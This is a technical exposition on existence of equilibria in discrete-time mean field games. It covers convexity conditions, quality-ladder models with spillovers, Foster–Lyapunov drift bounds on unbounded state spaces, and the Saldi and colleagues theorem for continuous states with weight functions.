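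For games played once, Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015) define equilibrium both for players who randomise independently and for distributions, and show that every equilibrium with independent randomisation induces an equilibrium distribution (*Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games*). In a game with finitely many players, a player who has randomised may regret her action once she sees what the others did. With a continuum of players and an exact law of large numbers, the realised distribution is the one she expected, so she does not regret her action.

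Neither reading explains why exactly $2/9$ of the players choose location 0, since each player is indifferent, but small differences in tastes can. Suppose that choosing location 0 brings an extra payoff $\eta$, which each player draws afresh every period from the uniform distribution on $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and let $\beta = 0.9$. A player chooses 0 if $0.54(1-3s_0) + \eta > 0$, so almost every player has a strict preference. In equilibrium about 27% of the players choose location 0 and $s_0 \approx 0.362$. If the range of $\eta$ is ten times smaller, the figures are 22.8% and 0.337. They approach $2/9$ and $1/3$ as the range shrinks to zero.

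If we count $\eta$ as part of the state, this is an equilibrium in pure strategies, and the basic proof applies with a small change. For each population, the best action is unique except at one value of $\eta$, which has probability zero. This is enough because the lemma requires continuous convergence only at almost every state.

### Conditions for convex values

Adlakha and colleagues, who use the long-run map, first show that its values are convex if players can randomise over a finite set of actions. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be invariant under the optimal strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The mixture $\lambda\mu_1 + (1-\lambda)\mu_2$ is then invariant under

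$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\lambda\,\mu_1(x)\,\pi_1(a \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_2(x)\,\pi_2(a \mid x)}{\lambda\,\mu_1(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_2(x)},$$

which weights each strategy by the mass it has in the state. Where the denominator is zero, any best action will do. The strategy $\pi$ is optimal because it uses only best actions.

The weights in the formula are needed because a plain average of two strategies need not produce the average of their long-run distributions. In the two-location game with a conjectured share of $1/3$, always choosing location 0 leads to a long-run share of 0.8, and always choosing one's current location leads to 0.5. The equal mixture of the two distributions has a share of 0.65. Under the formula, players choose 0 with certainty in location 0 and with probability $2/7$ in location 1, which keeps the share at 0.65. A plain average of the strategies uses probability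 $1/2$ in location 1, and the share settles at 0.71.

They also show that the values are convex if the best strategy is unique for every population, because the invariant distributions of a single Markov chain solve a system of linear equations. They give two sets of conditions for uniqueness.

The first is the "unique investment choice" condition of Doraszelski and Satterthwaite. States are nonnegative integers, actions form a compact interval, and the payoff is concave and strictly decreasing in the action. The transition probabilities must have the form

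$$p(x' \mid x,a,\mu) = g_1(x,a,\mu)\,g_2(x',x,\mu) + g_3(x',x,\mu),$$

where $g_1$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave in $a$. The action then affects the future only through the number $g_1$. Apart from terms that do not involve $a$, a player maximises

$$r(x,a,\mu) + \beta\,W\,g_1(x,a,\mu), \qquad W = \sum_{x'} V(x',\mu)\,g_2(x',x,\mu).$$

If $W > 0$, this is strictly concave in $a$ and has one maximiser. If $W \le 0$, it is strictly decreasing, so the lowest action is the only maximiser. The argument works for any value function, so we don't need to show that $V$ is concave or increasing.

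Their model of competition in product quality satisfies this condition. An investment of $a$ succeeds with probability $g_1 = \alpha a/(1+\alpha a)$ and raises quality by one level, while depreciation independently lowers it by one level with probability $\delta$. Above the lowest level,

$$W = (1-\delta)\,[V(x+1) - V(x)] + \delta\,[V(x) - V(x-1)],$$

which averages the value of gaining a level and the value of not losing one. If a unit of investment costs $d$, the best investment is $(\sqrt{\alpha\beta W/d} - 1)/\alpha$, or zero if this is negative. With $\alpha = d = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $W = 10$, the firm invests 2 and succeeds with probability $2/3$.

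The second set of conditions allows states and actions with several dimensions. It requires that

- the action set is convex;
- the payoff is strictly increasing in the state, and higher states lead to stochastically higher next states;
- the payoff is concave in the action, and so is the expected value of $u(x')$, where $x'$ is the next state, for every nondecreasing function $u$, with at least one of the two strictly concave.

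Adlakha and colleagues call the kernel property in the last condition stochastic concavity. The first two conditions imply, by value iteration, that $V$ is strictly increasing in the state. The expected value of $V$ next period is then concave in the action, and the player's problem is strictly concave.

Light and Weintraub's conditions instead require $V$ to be concave in the state. The two approaches suit different models. Stochastic concavity holds in the quality model, where a firm chooses the probability of moving up one level. It fails in the capacity model, where a firm chooses how far to move and the next state is $x/2 + a + z$, because the expected value of $u(x/2+a+z)$ is concave in $a$ for concave $u$ but not for every increasing $u$. The best investment in the capacity model is nevertheless unique.

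### When to insist on pure strategies

Adlakha and colleagues note that many applications call for equilibria in pure strategies. An investment rule that gives one amount for each state is easier to compare with data, especially if firms in the same position invest the same amount. Light and Weintraub's uniqueness theorem also assumes a single best action. With few players, a randomised strategy makes the population itself random, so interpreting the strategy as a fixed division of the players among actions is at best approximate.

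Requiring a unique best strategy restricts the model. With finitely many actions, such a strategy cannot respond to the population, so a modeller who wants pure strategies usually has to make the action continuous and its effects concave. This excludes fixed costs and indivisible choices, such as whether to open a plant. In the numerical example of the quality model, investing 2 gives the firm a net gain of $0.9 \times 10 \times 2/3 - 2 = 4$. If any positive investment also carries a fixed cost of 4, the firm is indifferent between investing 2 and investing nothing. It invests about 2 if $W$ is slightly larger and nothing if $W$ is slightly smaller, so the best response jumps, as in the two-location game. Randomisation restores convexity here. But with a continuous range of investments, the fixed cost also makes the payoff discontinuous at zero, so the theorem above applies directly only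 if investment is restricted to a finite grid.

Equilibria often require little randomisation. Adlakha and colleagues point out that if payoffs satisfy suitable concavity assumptions, players restricted to a grid of actions mix only between two adjacent ones. The number of states in which players randomise can also be limited. If an equilibrium population distribution $\mu$ has $K$ occupied states and there are finitely many actions, the state-action distributions that use only best actions and keep $\mu$ stationary satisfy $K$ equations for the mass in each state and $K$ for the inflow, one of which is redundant. These distributions form a polytope whose corners each have at most $2K-1$ positive entries. Each occupied state has at least one positive entry, so some equilibrium with the same population distribution has players randomising in at most $K-1$ states.

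## Countable state spaces without an upper bound

On the nonnegative integers, an existence proof needs a compact set of distributions that the fixed-point map sends into itself. Adlakha and colleagues construct one for vectors of nonnegative integers, using only conditions on payoffs and transitions. Most of their proof shows that players do not want to keep increasing their states forever.

### Truncated grids and escaping mass

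Adlakha and colleagues add spillovers to the quality ladder of the previous section. Firms also learn from their rivals, so an investment of $a$ succeeds with probability $\alpha e/(1+\alpha e)$, where $e = a + \gamma S$ is effective investment, $S$ is a weighted share of the rivals and $\gamma$ is the strength of the spillover. Let $\alpha = 1$ and let the depreciation probability be $\delta = 0.2$. Suppose for now that every rival has weight 1, so $S = 1$, and that investment is so expensive that no firm invests. Then $e = \gamma$ in every state.

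A firm moves up with probability $0.8e/(1+e)$ and, unless it is at 0, down with probability $0.2/(1+e)$. Above state 0, the expected change, or drift, is $e/(1+e) - 0.2$. In a stationary distribution, as many firms move from $x$ to $x+1$ as move back, so the share of firms at $x+1$ is $4e$ times the share at $x$.

| Effective investment | Drift | Factor per step | Stationary distribution on all integers | On a long grid capped at $K$ |
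|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.109 | 0.4 | 60% of firms at 0, 24% at 1, and so on | almost the same |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | none | equal shares in all states |
| 0.375 | +0.073 | 1.5 | none | about a third of firms at $K$ |

Every capped grid has an equilibrium, whatever $\gamma$ is. If $\gamma = 0.375$, the equilibrium distribution is concentrated at the top of the grid for every cap $K$. As $K$ grows, the share of firms in any fixed state tends to zero, so in the limit all the mass is at infinity.

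One can still prove that an equilibrium exists by solving the game on larger and larger grids and taking a limit, if the equilibria on the grids form a tight family. But tightness requires the same bound on the tails as a direct proof does.

A truncated model can put all its mass on the top state even when the unbounded model has a stationary distribution. Infanger, Glynn and Liu (2022) give an example in *On Convergence of General Truncation-Augmentation Schemes for Approximating Stationary Distributions*. From an even state the chain returns to 0 or moves up one, each with probability $1/2$, and from an odd state it always moves up one. In the long run it spends a third of its time at 0. If we cap the grid at an odd number and make the chain stay put when it tries to leave, it never leaves the cap once it gets there, so all the stationary mass is at the cap. Infanger and colleagues prove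 that truncation works, however we redirect the moves that would leave the grid, if the chain satisfies a drift condition and we cut the grid where the function in that condition exceeds a given level. Cutting at any $K$ is safe if the chain has a stationary distribution and a higher state today makes higher states tomorrow more likely, as in the first row of the table.

### The map and the moment norm

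Adlakha and colleagues use the long-run map, whose fixed points are the population distributions of stationary equilibria. It sends $\mu$ to the set $\Lambda(\mu)$ of all distributions $\nu$ that satisfy

$$\nu(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x, g(x), \mu)\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every state } y$$

for some strategy $g$ that is optimal against $\mu$. On an unbounded grid $\Lambda(\mu)$ can be empty, so a proof must show that it is not.

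Weak convergence is often too weak here. Suppose that a share $1/n$ of the firms is in state $n$ and the rest are at 0. These distributions converge weakly to the one with all firms at 0, but the average state is 1 for every $n$ and 0 in the limit. A payoff that depends on the average is therefore not continuous. Adlakha and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by

$$\|\mu - \nu\|_{1,p} = \sum_x |x|^p\,|\mu(x)-\nu(x)|,$$

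with $|x|^p$ replaced by $\sum_i x_i^p$ if the state is a vector. State 0 has weight zero, which does no harm, because the other shares determine the share at 0. With $p = 1$ the distributions in the example stay at distance 1 from their weak limit. With $p = 1/2$ the distance is $1/\sqrt n$, so they do converge.

The exponent should be just large enough to make payoffs and transitions continuous. In the quality ladder a firm earns

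$$r(x,a,\mu) = \frac{c\,(x+1)^{\theta}}{\sum_y (y+1)^{\theta}\mu(y)} - d\,a,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\theta$ measures how much consumers value quality. Rivals matter through a moment of order $\theta$, so $p = \theta$ is the natural choice.

### The assumptions

Apart from the conditions for convex values in the previous section, the theorem needs six assumptions. For a scalar state they are:

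- *Bounded increments.* The state changes by at most $M$ per period.
- *Polynomial payoff growth.* The action set is compact, and $|r(x,a,\mu)| \le K(1+x)^n$ for some $K$ and $n$.
- *Continuity.* In each state, the payoff and the transition probabilities are continuous in the action and the population, with the moment norm for the population.
- *Vanishing gain from higher states.* For every fixed $k \ge 0$,
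$$\limsup_{x\to\infty}\ \sup_{a,\mu}\,\big[r(x+k,a,\mu) - r(x,a,\mu)\big] \le 0.$$
- *Order.* A higher state or action leads to stochastically higher next states, but a higher state leads to stochastically lower increments.
- *Negative drift under myopically good actions.* There is a compact set $A'$ of actions such that any action outside it earns less today than some lower action in $A'$, by an amount that depends only on the distance between the two and increases with it. From some state on, every action in $A'$ has negative drift, whatever the population. The largest drift over all populations is also continuous in the action.

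If the state is a vector, its coordinates must also move independently, given the current state, action and population.

Under the first two assumptions, the state can rise by at most $tM$ in $t$ periods, so payoffs grow at most polynomially along any path while discounting shrinks them geometrically. The Bellman operator need not be a contraction in the usual sense, because the value function is unbounded. But if we divide functions by $(1+x)^n$ before comparing them, applying the operator enough times gives a contraction. With $M = n = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound $\beta^k(1+kM)^n$ on the contraction factor first falls below 1 after $k = 34$ applications.

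Bounded increments also simplify the proof that $\Lambda$ has a closed graph. Let $\mu_n \to \mu$ and $\nu_n \to \nu$ with $\nu_n \in \Lambda(\mu_n)$, and let $g_n$ be the corresponding optimal strategies. There are countably many states and the action set is compact, so a subsequence of the $g_n$ converges in every state to a strategy $g$. Since the value function is continuous in the population, $g$ is optimal against $\mu$. Only states within $M$ of $y$ can lead to $y$, so the equation that defines $\nu_n(y)$ is a finite sum, and we can take the limit term by term. On a continuum of states, the subsequence $g_n$ may not exist, as the strategies that choose binary digits showed.

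The last three assumptions limit growth. Suppose that a player in a high state $x$ takes an action $a$ at some distance from $A'$. Let her switch to the better lower action $a'$ for one period, and afterwards copy the actions she would have taken anyway. She gains a fixed amount today. By the order assumption we can build the old and the new path from the same random shocks, so that the new one never rises above the old one and never falls more than $2M$ below it. Her future loss is then the discounted payoff difference between states at most $2M$ apart. All of these states are high in the near future, so the difference is close to zero, and discounting takes care of the rest. For large enough $x$ the switch pays, which contradicts the optimality of $a$. Optimal actions therefore approach $A'$ as the state grows, and because drift is continuous in the action, there are $\varepsilon > 0$ and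 $\bar K$ such that

$$\text{the drift is at most } -\varepsilon \text{ in every state } x \ge \bar K,$$

for every population and every strategy that is optimal against it.

### The drift criterion

Negative drift in high states bounds the long-run distribution. The tool is the Foster–Lyapunov criterion, which Glynn and Zeevi, in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, state in the following form. Let $P$ be the transition matrix of a Markov chain, and suppose that there are nonnegative functions $U$ and $h$ and a constant $b$ with

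$$\sum_y P(x,y)\,U(y) \le U(x) - h(x) + b \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Then $\sum_x h(x)\,\nu(x) \le b$ for every invariant distribution $\nu$.

It is tempting to average both sides over $\nu$ and cancel the average of $U$, but that average may be infinite. In the first row of the table, $U(x) = 2.5^x$ satisfies the inequality with $h = 0$ and $b = 0.11$, and its average is infinite. A safe proof starts from a fixed state $x$ and adds up the inequality over $n$ periods. This gives

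$$\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_x\,h(x_t) \le \frac{U(x)}{n} + b.$$

We replace $h$ by $h_k = \min(h,k)$, so that the left-hand side is also at most $k$. Averaging over $\nu$ turns the left-hand side into $\sum_x h_k(x)\nu(x)$, and as $n \to \infty$ the average of the right-hand side, capped at $k$, tends to at most $b$. Letting $k \to \infty$ gives $\sum_x h(x)\nu(x) \le b$.

If $h(x) \to \infty$ and increments are bounded, the same inequality implies that an invariant distribution exists. Let $\nu_n$ be the average distribution of the state over the first $n$ periods, starting from $x$. The average of $h$ under $\nu_n$ is bounded uniformly in $n$, so the $\nu_n$ are tight and a subsequence converges. Running the chain for one more period changes $\nu_n$ by at most $2/n$ in total variation, so the limit is invariant.

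To apply the criterion, take $U(x) = x^2$. If $z$ is the increment, then $(x+z)^2 = x^2 + 2xz + z^2$, so $U$ changes on average by at most $-2\varepsilon x + M^2$ in states above $\bar K$ and by at most $2Mx + M^2$ below. The inequality therefore holds with $h(x) = 2\varepsilon x$ and $b = 2(M+\varepsilon)\bar K + M^2$, and every invariant distribution satisfies

$$\sum_x x\,\nu(x) \le \left(1+\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)\bar K + \frac{M^2}{2\varepsilon}.$$

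In the first row of the table the drift is negative from state 1 on, and a direct calculation with $U(x) = x^2$ bounds the average state by $0.255/0.218 \approx 1.17$, while the true average is $2/3$. If the drift is at most $-0.109$ only from state 20 on, the general formula gives a bound of 208. This bound is very crude, but it holds for every element of every set $\Lambda(\mu)$ because the formula does not contain $\mu$. With $U(x) = x^3$ we can then bound the average of $x^2$, and we can bound the averages of all higher powers in the same way.

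### The compact set

Choose a whole number $q > p$, and let $B$ be the bound on the average of $x^q$. Define

$$C = \Big\{\mu : \sum_x x^q \mu(x) \le B\Big\}.$$

The set $C$ is nonempty and convex, and $\Lambda(\mu) \subseteq C$ for every $\mu$. It is also compact in the moment norm. Since $C$ is tight, every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges in each state to a distribution satisfying the same bound. States above $N$ contribute at most $B/N^{q-p}$ to the moment of order $p$ for every member of $C$, so the subsequence also converges in the norm. A bound on the moment of order $p$ alone would not guarantee compactness. For example, the distributions with a share $1/n$ of the firms in state $n$ and the rest in state 0 all have average 1, but no subsequence converges in the norm with $p = 1$.

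Since $\Lambda$ has nonempty convex values and a closed graph, the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a $\mu \in C$ with $\mu \in \Lambda(\mu)$. So a stationary equilibrium exists, and all stationary equilibria lie in $C$. Adlakha and colleagues call such distributions light-tailed, and their theorem about games with finitely many players relies on this property.

### The quality ladder and other applications

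Without spillovers, Adlakha and colleagues prove that the quality ladder has a stationary equilibrium if $\theta < 1$. The only assumption that takes work to check is that the gain from a higher state vanishes. One more level of quality raises revenue by at most $c\,[(x+2)^\theta - (x+1)^\theta]$, which tends to zero as $x$ grows exactly when $\theta < 1$. Investment costs money today and raises revenue only from the next period, so $A' = \{0\}$, and a firm that does not invest has drift $-\delta$. With $\theta = 1/2$, $\alpha = c = d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, a firm whose rivals are all at 0 stops investing at about state 20, and earlier if its rivals have higher quality.

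With spillovers, a firm that does not invest can still rise. In the version of Adlakha and colleagues only rivals with higher quality count, with weights $\zeta(y)$. The largest possible effective investment without own investment is $\gamma \sup_y \zeta(y)$, and the drift is then negative if

$$\gamma < \frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)\,\alpha\,\sup_y \zeta(y)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and weights of at most 1, the condition is $\gamma < 0.25$. A spillover of $\gamma = 0.1$ satisfies it, and the drift is then $-0.109$ (first row of the table).

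In the learning-by-doing model, the state $x$ is a firm's experience, the action is its output $s$, which must be a whole number, and producing more makes a gain in experience more likely. Firms produce to earn profits today, so zero is not the only myopically good action. Let $s^*$ be the output that maximizes today's profit for a firm with unlimited experience when its rivals produce nothing, so that the price is as high as possible. An equilibrium exists if all outputs up to $s^*$ have negative drift in high states. Suppose that the cost is $s^2/(x+1) + s^2/10$, the highest price is 4, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Then $s^* = 20$, and the drift is negative for outputs below 25, so the condition holds. If the highest price is 6, $s^* = 30$ and the condition fails. This may be too strict, because the assumption requires negative drift against every population, including populations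 that could never arise in equilibrium. If the price starts at 6 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of average output, it is 4 when everyone produces 20, and an experienced firm's best output today is then 20, which has negative drift.

Two further applications need assumptions of different strength. When firms hold inventories and bid for supplies, holding costs make a large stock unprofitable, so it is enough to assume that expected demand is positive. When consumers search for good products, some effort is worthwhile even for a consumer who ignores the future, so effort must cost enough that her state has negative drift under the effort she would choose. For example, if a unit of effort raises average quality by 1, the variance of quality is at most 0.5, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, then effort must cost more than 1 per unit.

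### When the conditions fail

The conditions are only sufficient. Adlakha and colleagues argue informally, but do not prove, that an equilibrium may fail to exist without them, for example in the quality ladder with $\theta \ge 1$.

For $\theta = 2$ there may be no equilibrium. Let $\alpha = c = d = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and let firms invest up to 1. Revenue is convex in the state, and value iteration preserves convexity, so firms in higher states invest at least as much as those in lower ones. The gain from moving up a level grows without bound, so investment reaches its cap in high enough states, where the drift is $+0.3$. If firms at 0 invest, they can reach every state, and no invariant distribution exists. The only other candidate has all firms at 0 and none investing. But moving up to state 1 would raise a firm's revenue from 1 to 4, so the marginal return at zero investment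 is at least $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 3 = 2.16$ per unit of cost, and firms would invest. If $\mu$ has an infinite second moment, revenue is zero and nobody invests, so all firms end up at 0 and $\mu$ is not stationary. Every capped grid still has an equilibrium.

For $\theta = 1$ an equilibrium exists for every $c$, although the gain from higher states does not vanish. The other parameters are as before, except that the cap on investment is at least 2. Each level of quality earns $R = c/(1+m)$ per period, where $m$ is the average state. Far from 0, a level is worth $10R$ and the firm invests $\sqrt{9R} - 1$, or nothing if this is negative. If $R < 0.174$, this investment is below 0.25, the drift is negative, and the firm's chain has exactly one invariant distribution. Its average $m(R)$ is continuous in $R$ and grows without bound as $R$ approaches 0.174. So $R\,(1+m(R))$ takes every positive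 value, and an $R$ at which it equals $c$ gives an equilibrium. The general proof does not work here. If $c = 1$ and all rivals are at 0, then $R = 1$ and the firm invests 2 in high states, so its state grows without bound and $\Lambda(\delta_0)$ is empty.

In this argument, the unknown is a single number instead of a distribution. Light uses the same structure to prove a more general existence theorem for non-compact state spaces. The theorem covers games in which the population matters only through finitely many aggregates with values in a compact set, and it requires that mass in the invariant distributions not escape to infinity.

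With spillovers and $\theta < 1$, an equilibrium exists without the condition on $\gamma$ if firms learn only from rivals in higher states. The gain from moving up a level shrinks to zero as the state grows, so no firm at or above some state $L$ invests, whatever the population. If all firms start at $L$ or below, none can rise above $L$, because a firm at $L$ doesn't invest and has no one to learn from. The one-period map therefore sends the set of distributions on $\{0, \dots, L\}$ into itself. The map is continuous because the best investment is unique, so Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium for every $\gamma$.

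When $\gamma$ is large, the equilibria no longer have a common bound. Let $\gamma = 1$, with weight 1 on every better rival. If no firm invests, a distribution with 44.5% of the firms in its top state $T$, 36.1% one level below, 14.0% two levels below and 4.0% three levels below stays constant over time, because firms that fall behind learn from those ahead. If $T$ is large, revenue per level is so small that no firm wants to invest, so every large $T$ gives an equilibrium. Each of these equilibria has bounded support, but no compact set contains all the supports.

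Adlakha and colleagues also draw conclusions about market structure from their conditions. When returns to higher states decrease, their theorem implies that all equilibria have light tails, so no firm dominates and the market is fragmented. When returns increase, they conjecture that the market becomes concentrated, with a few firms taking most of the demand. These examples give the conjecture mixed support. With $\theta = 2$ firms do want to grow without limit, but with $\theta = 1$, which they also count as increasing returns, the equilibrium has a light tail. For strong spillovers they suggest that a few firms might grow large while many small ones free-ride on them, but in the equilibria with $\gamma = 1$ almost all firms are within a few levels of the leaders.

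## Continuous state spaces without a bound and populations that change over time

On the nonnegative integers, most of the proof went into showing that players stop growing. We can skip that step if we only ask whether an equilibrium exists along a path from a given initial distribution. Saldi and colleagues answer this question for unbounded continuous state spaces such as $\mathbb{R}^n$. Their players minimise a cost $c(x,a,\mu)$ instead of maximising a payoff.

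### The state space and the weight function

A Polish space is a separable space whose topology comes from a complete metric, one in which every Cauchy sequence converges. Examples are $\mathbb{R}^n$ and its closed subsets, such as the integers in $\mathbb{R}$. The proof uses the facts that, on such spaces, every weakly convergent sequence of distributions is tight and every state-action distribution splits into a distribution of states and a randomised strategy.

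Saldi and colleagues also assume that the state space $X$ is locally compact, meaning that every point has a compact neighbourhood, and that there is a continuous weight function $w : X \to [1,\infty)$ for which every set $\{x : w(x) \le m\}$ is compact. On the real line, $w(x) = 1 + x^2$ is an example. Like the moment bounds of the previous section, a common bound on the average of $w$ makes a family of distributions tight. The weight function already implies local compactness, because each state $x$ has the neighbourhood $\{w < w(x)+1\}$, which lies in the compact set $\{w \le w(x)+1\}$.

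### The assumptions

- *Cost.* The cost is continuous in $(x,a,\mu)$, with weak convergence for $\mu$.
- *Actions.* The action set $A$ is compact and the same in every state.
- *Growth of the weight.* There is a number $\alpha$ such that, for all $x$, $a$ and $\mu$,
$$\int_X w(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu) \le \alpha\,w(x).$$
- *Transitions.* The kernel is weakly continuous, and the integral on the left-hand side above is continuous in $(x,a,\mu)$.
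- *Start.* The average weight $M = \int w\,d\mu_0$ is finite.
- *Growth of the cost.* There are numbers $R$ and $\gamma \ge 1$ such that $c(x,a,\mu) \le \gamma^t R\,w(x)$ at each date $t$, for every population whose average weight is at most $\alpha^t M$.
- *Discounting.* $\alpha\beta\gamma < 1$.

Because the cost is continuous and $A$ is compact, best actions exist and limits of best actions are also best. The growth factor $\alpha$ limits how fast the population can spread out. It is at least 1 because the expected weight next period cannot fall below the smallest value of $w$.

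The second half of the transition assumption is there because costs may be unbounded. Suppose that a player at a small $x > 0$ jumps to $1/x$ with probability $x^2$ and otherwise moves to 0, while a player at 0 stays there. The kernel is weakly continuous at 0, but the expected square of the next state is 1 for every small $x > 0$ and 0 at $x = 0$. If the next period's cost is the square of the state, the expected cost is therefore discontinuous at 0.

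The last condition keeps the discounted cost finite. A player in state $x$ at date $t$ has an expected weight of at most $\alpha^k w(x)$ after $k$ periods, so her expected cost is then at most $\gamma^{t+k}R\,\alpha^k w(x)$. Discounting and adding up gives at most

$$L_t\,w(x), \qquad L_t = \frac{\gamma^t R}{1-\alpha\beta\gamma}.$$

If the cost is bounded, we can use a constant in place of $w$ in this calculation. Then $\beta < 1$ is enough, $\alpha$ can be any number, and the weight function is needed only for compactness. Saldi and colleagues say only that the bounded case needs slight changes to the proofs, but their later theorems for bounded costs have no condition linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

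### The proof

Let $\Xi$ be the set of sequences $\tau = (\tau_0, \tau_1, \dots)$ of state-action distributions that satisfy $\int w\,d\tau_{t,X} \le \alpha^t M$ at every date $t$, where $\tau_{t,X}$ is the distribution of states under $\tau_t$. At each date, the distributions that satisfy the bound form a convex set. This set is tight because $A$ is compact, and closed because the average of a nonnegative continuous function cannot jump up in a weak limit, so it is compact. We say that sequences converge if they converge weakly at each date. Under this notion of convergence, a product of countably many compact sets is compact, so $\Xi$ is compact even if the bounds grow without limit over time.

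*The value functions.* Fix $\tau \in \Xi$, and let $J_t(x)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost from date $t$ on for a player in state $x$ who faces the population path $(\tau_{t,X})$. The Bellman operator at date $t$ is

$$(T_t u)(x) = \min_{a \in A}\left[c(x,a,\tau_{t,X}) + \beta\int_X u(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\tau_{t,X})\right],$$

and $J_t = T_t J_{t+1}$. In the weighted norm $\|u\|_w = \sup_x |u(x)|/w(x)$, each $T_t$ shrinks distances by the factor $\alpha\beta$. Because the population changes, the value function changes too, and we need a contraction on whole sequences $(u_0, u_1, \dots)$. Saldi and colleagues measure the distance between two sequences by

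$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty \sigma^{-t}\,\|u_t - v_t\|_w, \qquad \gamma < \sigma < \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}.$$

The lower limit on $\sigma$ makes the sum finite, since $\|J_t\|_w$ may grow like $\gamma^t$. The upper limit makes the map $(u_t) \mapsto (T_t u_{t+1})$ a contraction with factor $\sigma\alpha\beta$. A suitable $\sigma$ exists exactly when $\alpha\beta\gamma < 1$. Applying the map $k$ times to zero gives the value functions of a problem that ends after $k$ periods, and these differ from $J_t(x)$ by at most $(\alpha\beta\gamma)^k L_t\,w(x)$. This bound is the same for every $\tau \in \Xi$.

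*The correspondence.* Define the loss from action $a$ in state $x$ at date $t$ as

$$\ell_t(x,a) = c(x,a,\tau_{t,X}) + \beta\int_X J_{t+1}(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\tau_{t,X}) - J_t(x) \ge 0.$$

Following Jovanovic and Rosenthal, let $\Gamma(\tau)$ be the intersection of two sets of sequences $\tau'$:

- (consistency) $\tau'_{0,X} = \mu_0$ and $\tau'_{t+1,X}(B) = \int p(B \mid x,a,\tau_{t,X})\,\tau_t(dx,da)$ for all $t$ and $B$;
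- (optimality) $\ell_t(x,a) = 0$ with $\tau'_t$-probability one, for all $t$.

Every member of $\Gamma(\tau)$ lies in $\Xi$, because the average weight grows by at most a factor of $\alpha$ each period. The arguments for compact state spaces, applied date by date, show that $\Gamma(\tau)$ is convex and nonempty. The proof of nonemptiness uses $\min(\ell_t,1)$ in place of the loss $\ell_t$, which may be unbounded.

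*The graph is closed.* Let $\tau^n \to \tau$ and $\xi^n \to \xi$ with $\xi^n \in \Gamma(\tau^n)$. The sequence $\xi$ satisfies consistency by the lemma on varying functions and distributions. For optimality we first show that the value functions $J^n_t$ belonging to $\tau^n$ converge to $J_t$ uniformly on compact sets. This is true of the value functions for $k$ remaining periods, by induction on $k$:

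1. With no periods left, both are zero.
2. If the claim holds for $k$ periods, the current costs and the expected future costs converge continuously in $(x,a)$. The future costs are unbounded, but they are at most a constant times $w$, and the average of $w$ converges by the transition assumption, so the lemma still applies.
3. Since $A$ is compact, the minima over $a$ converge uniformly on compact sets, which proves the claim for $k+1$ periods.

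The error from stopping after $k$ periods is at most $(\alpha\beta\gamma)^k L_t\,w(x)$ for every $n$, and $w$ is bounded on compact sets. So $J^n_t \to J_t$ uniformly on compact sets.

We cannot expect uniform convergence on the whole space. If the cost is $(1+m)x^2$, where $m$ depends on the population, and $m_n \to m$, the costs differ by $|m_n - m|\,x^2$, which is small on any bounded interval but unbounded on the real line. Uniform convergence on compact sets is enough, because for continuous functions it is equivalent to continuous convergence. The losses $\ell^n_t$ therefore converge continuously to $\ell_t$, and the lemma gives

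$$\int \min(\ell_t,1)\,d\xi_t = \lim_{n\to\infty}\int \min(\ell^n_t,1)\,d\xi^n_t = 0.$$

Hence $\ell_t = 0$ with $\xi_t$-probability one, and $\xi \in \Gamma(\tau)$.

Saldi and colleagues prove this last step differently, and their argument contains an error. They interchange two limits to conclude that, for infinitely many $n$, $\xi^n_t$ puts probability close to one on the pairs that are optimal against the limit $\tau$. This can fail. For example, let the cost be $|a - m|$, where $m$ is the average of a bounded function of the state, with $m = 1/n$ under $\tau^n$ and $m = 0$ in the limit. Every player then chooses $1/n$, so the action that is optimal in the limit has probability zero for every $n$. Their conclusion that $\xi_t$ puts probability one on optimal pairs is still correct, and the argument with the truncated loss proves it.

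*A fixed point is an equilibrium.* The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a $\tau$ with $\tau \in \Gamma(\tau)$. Split each $\tau_t$ into the distribution of states $\mu_t$ and a randomised strategy $\pi_t$. The path is consistent by construction. The expected cost of any strategy exceeds the minimum by the sum over $t$ of $\beta^t$ times its expected loss at date $t$, and under $(\pi_t)$ this sum is zero. $\square$

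The theorem also holds for a game that ends at a fixed date, even without discounting. Backward induction from the last date then gives the value functions, so the proof does not need a contraction. *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs* (Więcek, 2023) extends the theory to several interacting populations and proves the existence of both stationary equilibria and equilibria that change over time.

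### Choosing the weight function

The weight function does not appear in the description of the game. We choose it, and a poor choice can make the theorem look much weaker than it is. Suppose that a player's next state is

$$x' = \tfrac12 x + a + z, \qquad a \in [-1,1],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal shock private to the player. Her cost is $x^2 + a^2 + \int \varphi(x-y)\,\mu(dy)$ with $\varphi(u) = e^{-u^2}$, so she wants to be near 0 but dislikes crowds. The interaction term is bounded and continuous under weak convergence. Since $x^2 + a^2 + 1 \le 2(1+x^2)$, we can take $\gamma = 1$ for any weight of the form $K + x^2$ with $K \ge 1$.

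The expected square of the next state is $(x/2 + a)^2 + 1$, which is at most $x^2/4 + |x| + 2$. The growth factor for $w(x) = K + x^2$ is therefore

$$\alpha = \sup_x \frac{K + 2 + |x| + x^2/4}{K + x^2}.$$

| Weight | $\alpha$ | Theorem covers $\beta$ below |
|---|---|---|
| $1+x^2$ | 3.09 | 0.32 |
| $10+x^2$ | 1.226 | 0.816 |
| $100+x^2$ | 1.023 | 0.977 |
| $1000+x^2$ | 1.0023 | 0.9977 |

With the obvious weight, $1 + x^2$, the theorem does not cover an ordinary discount factor such as 0.95, because a player at 0, where the weight is 1, can reach an expected weight of 3 in one period. The ratio is large even though the move is small. Adding a large constant to the weight brings the ratio close to 1 without changing the game or which families of distributions have a bounded average weight.

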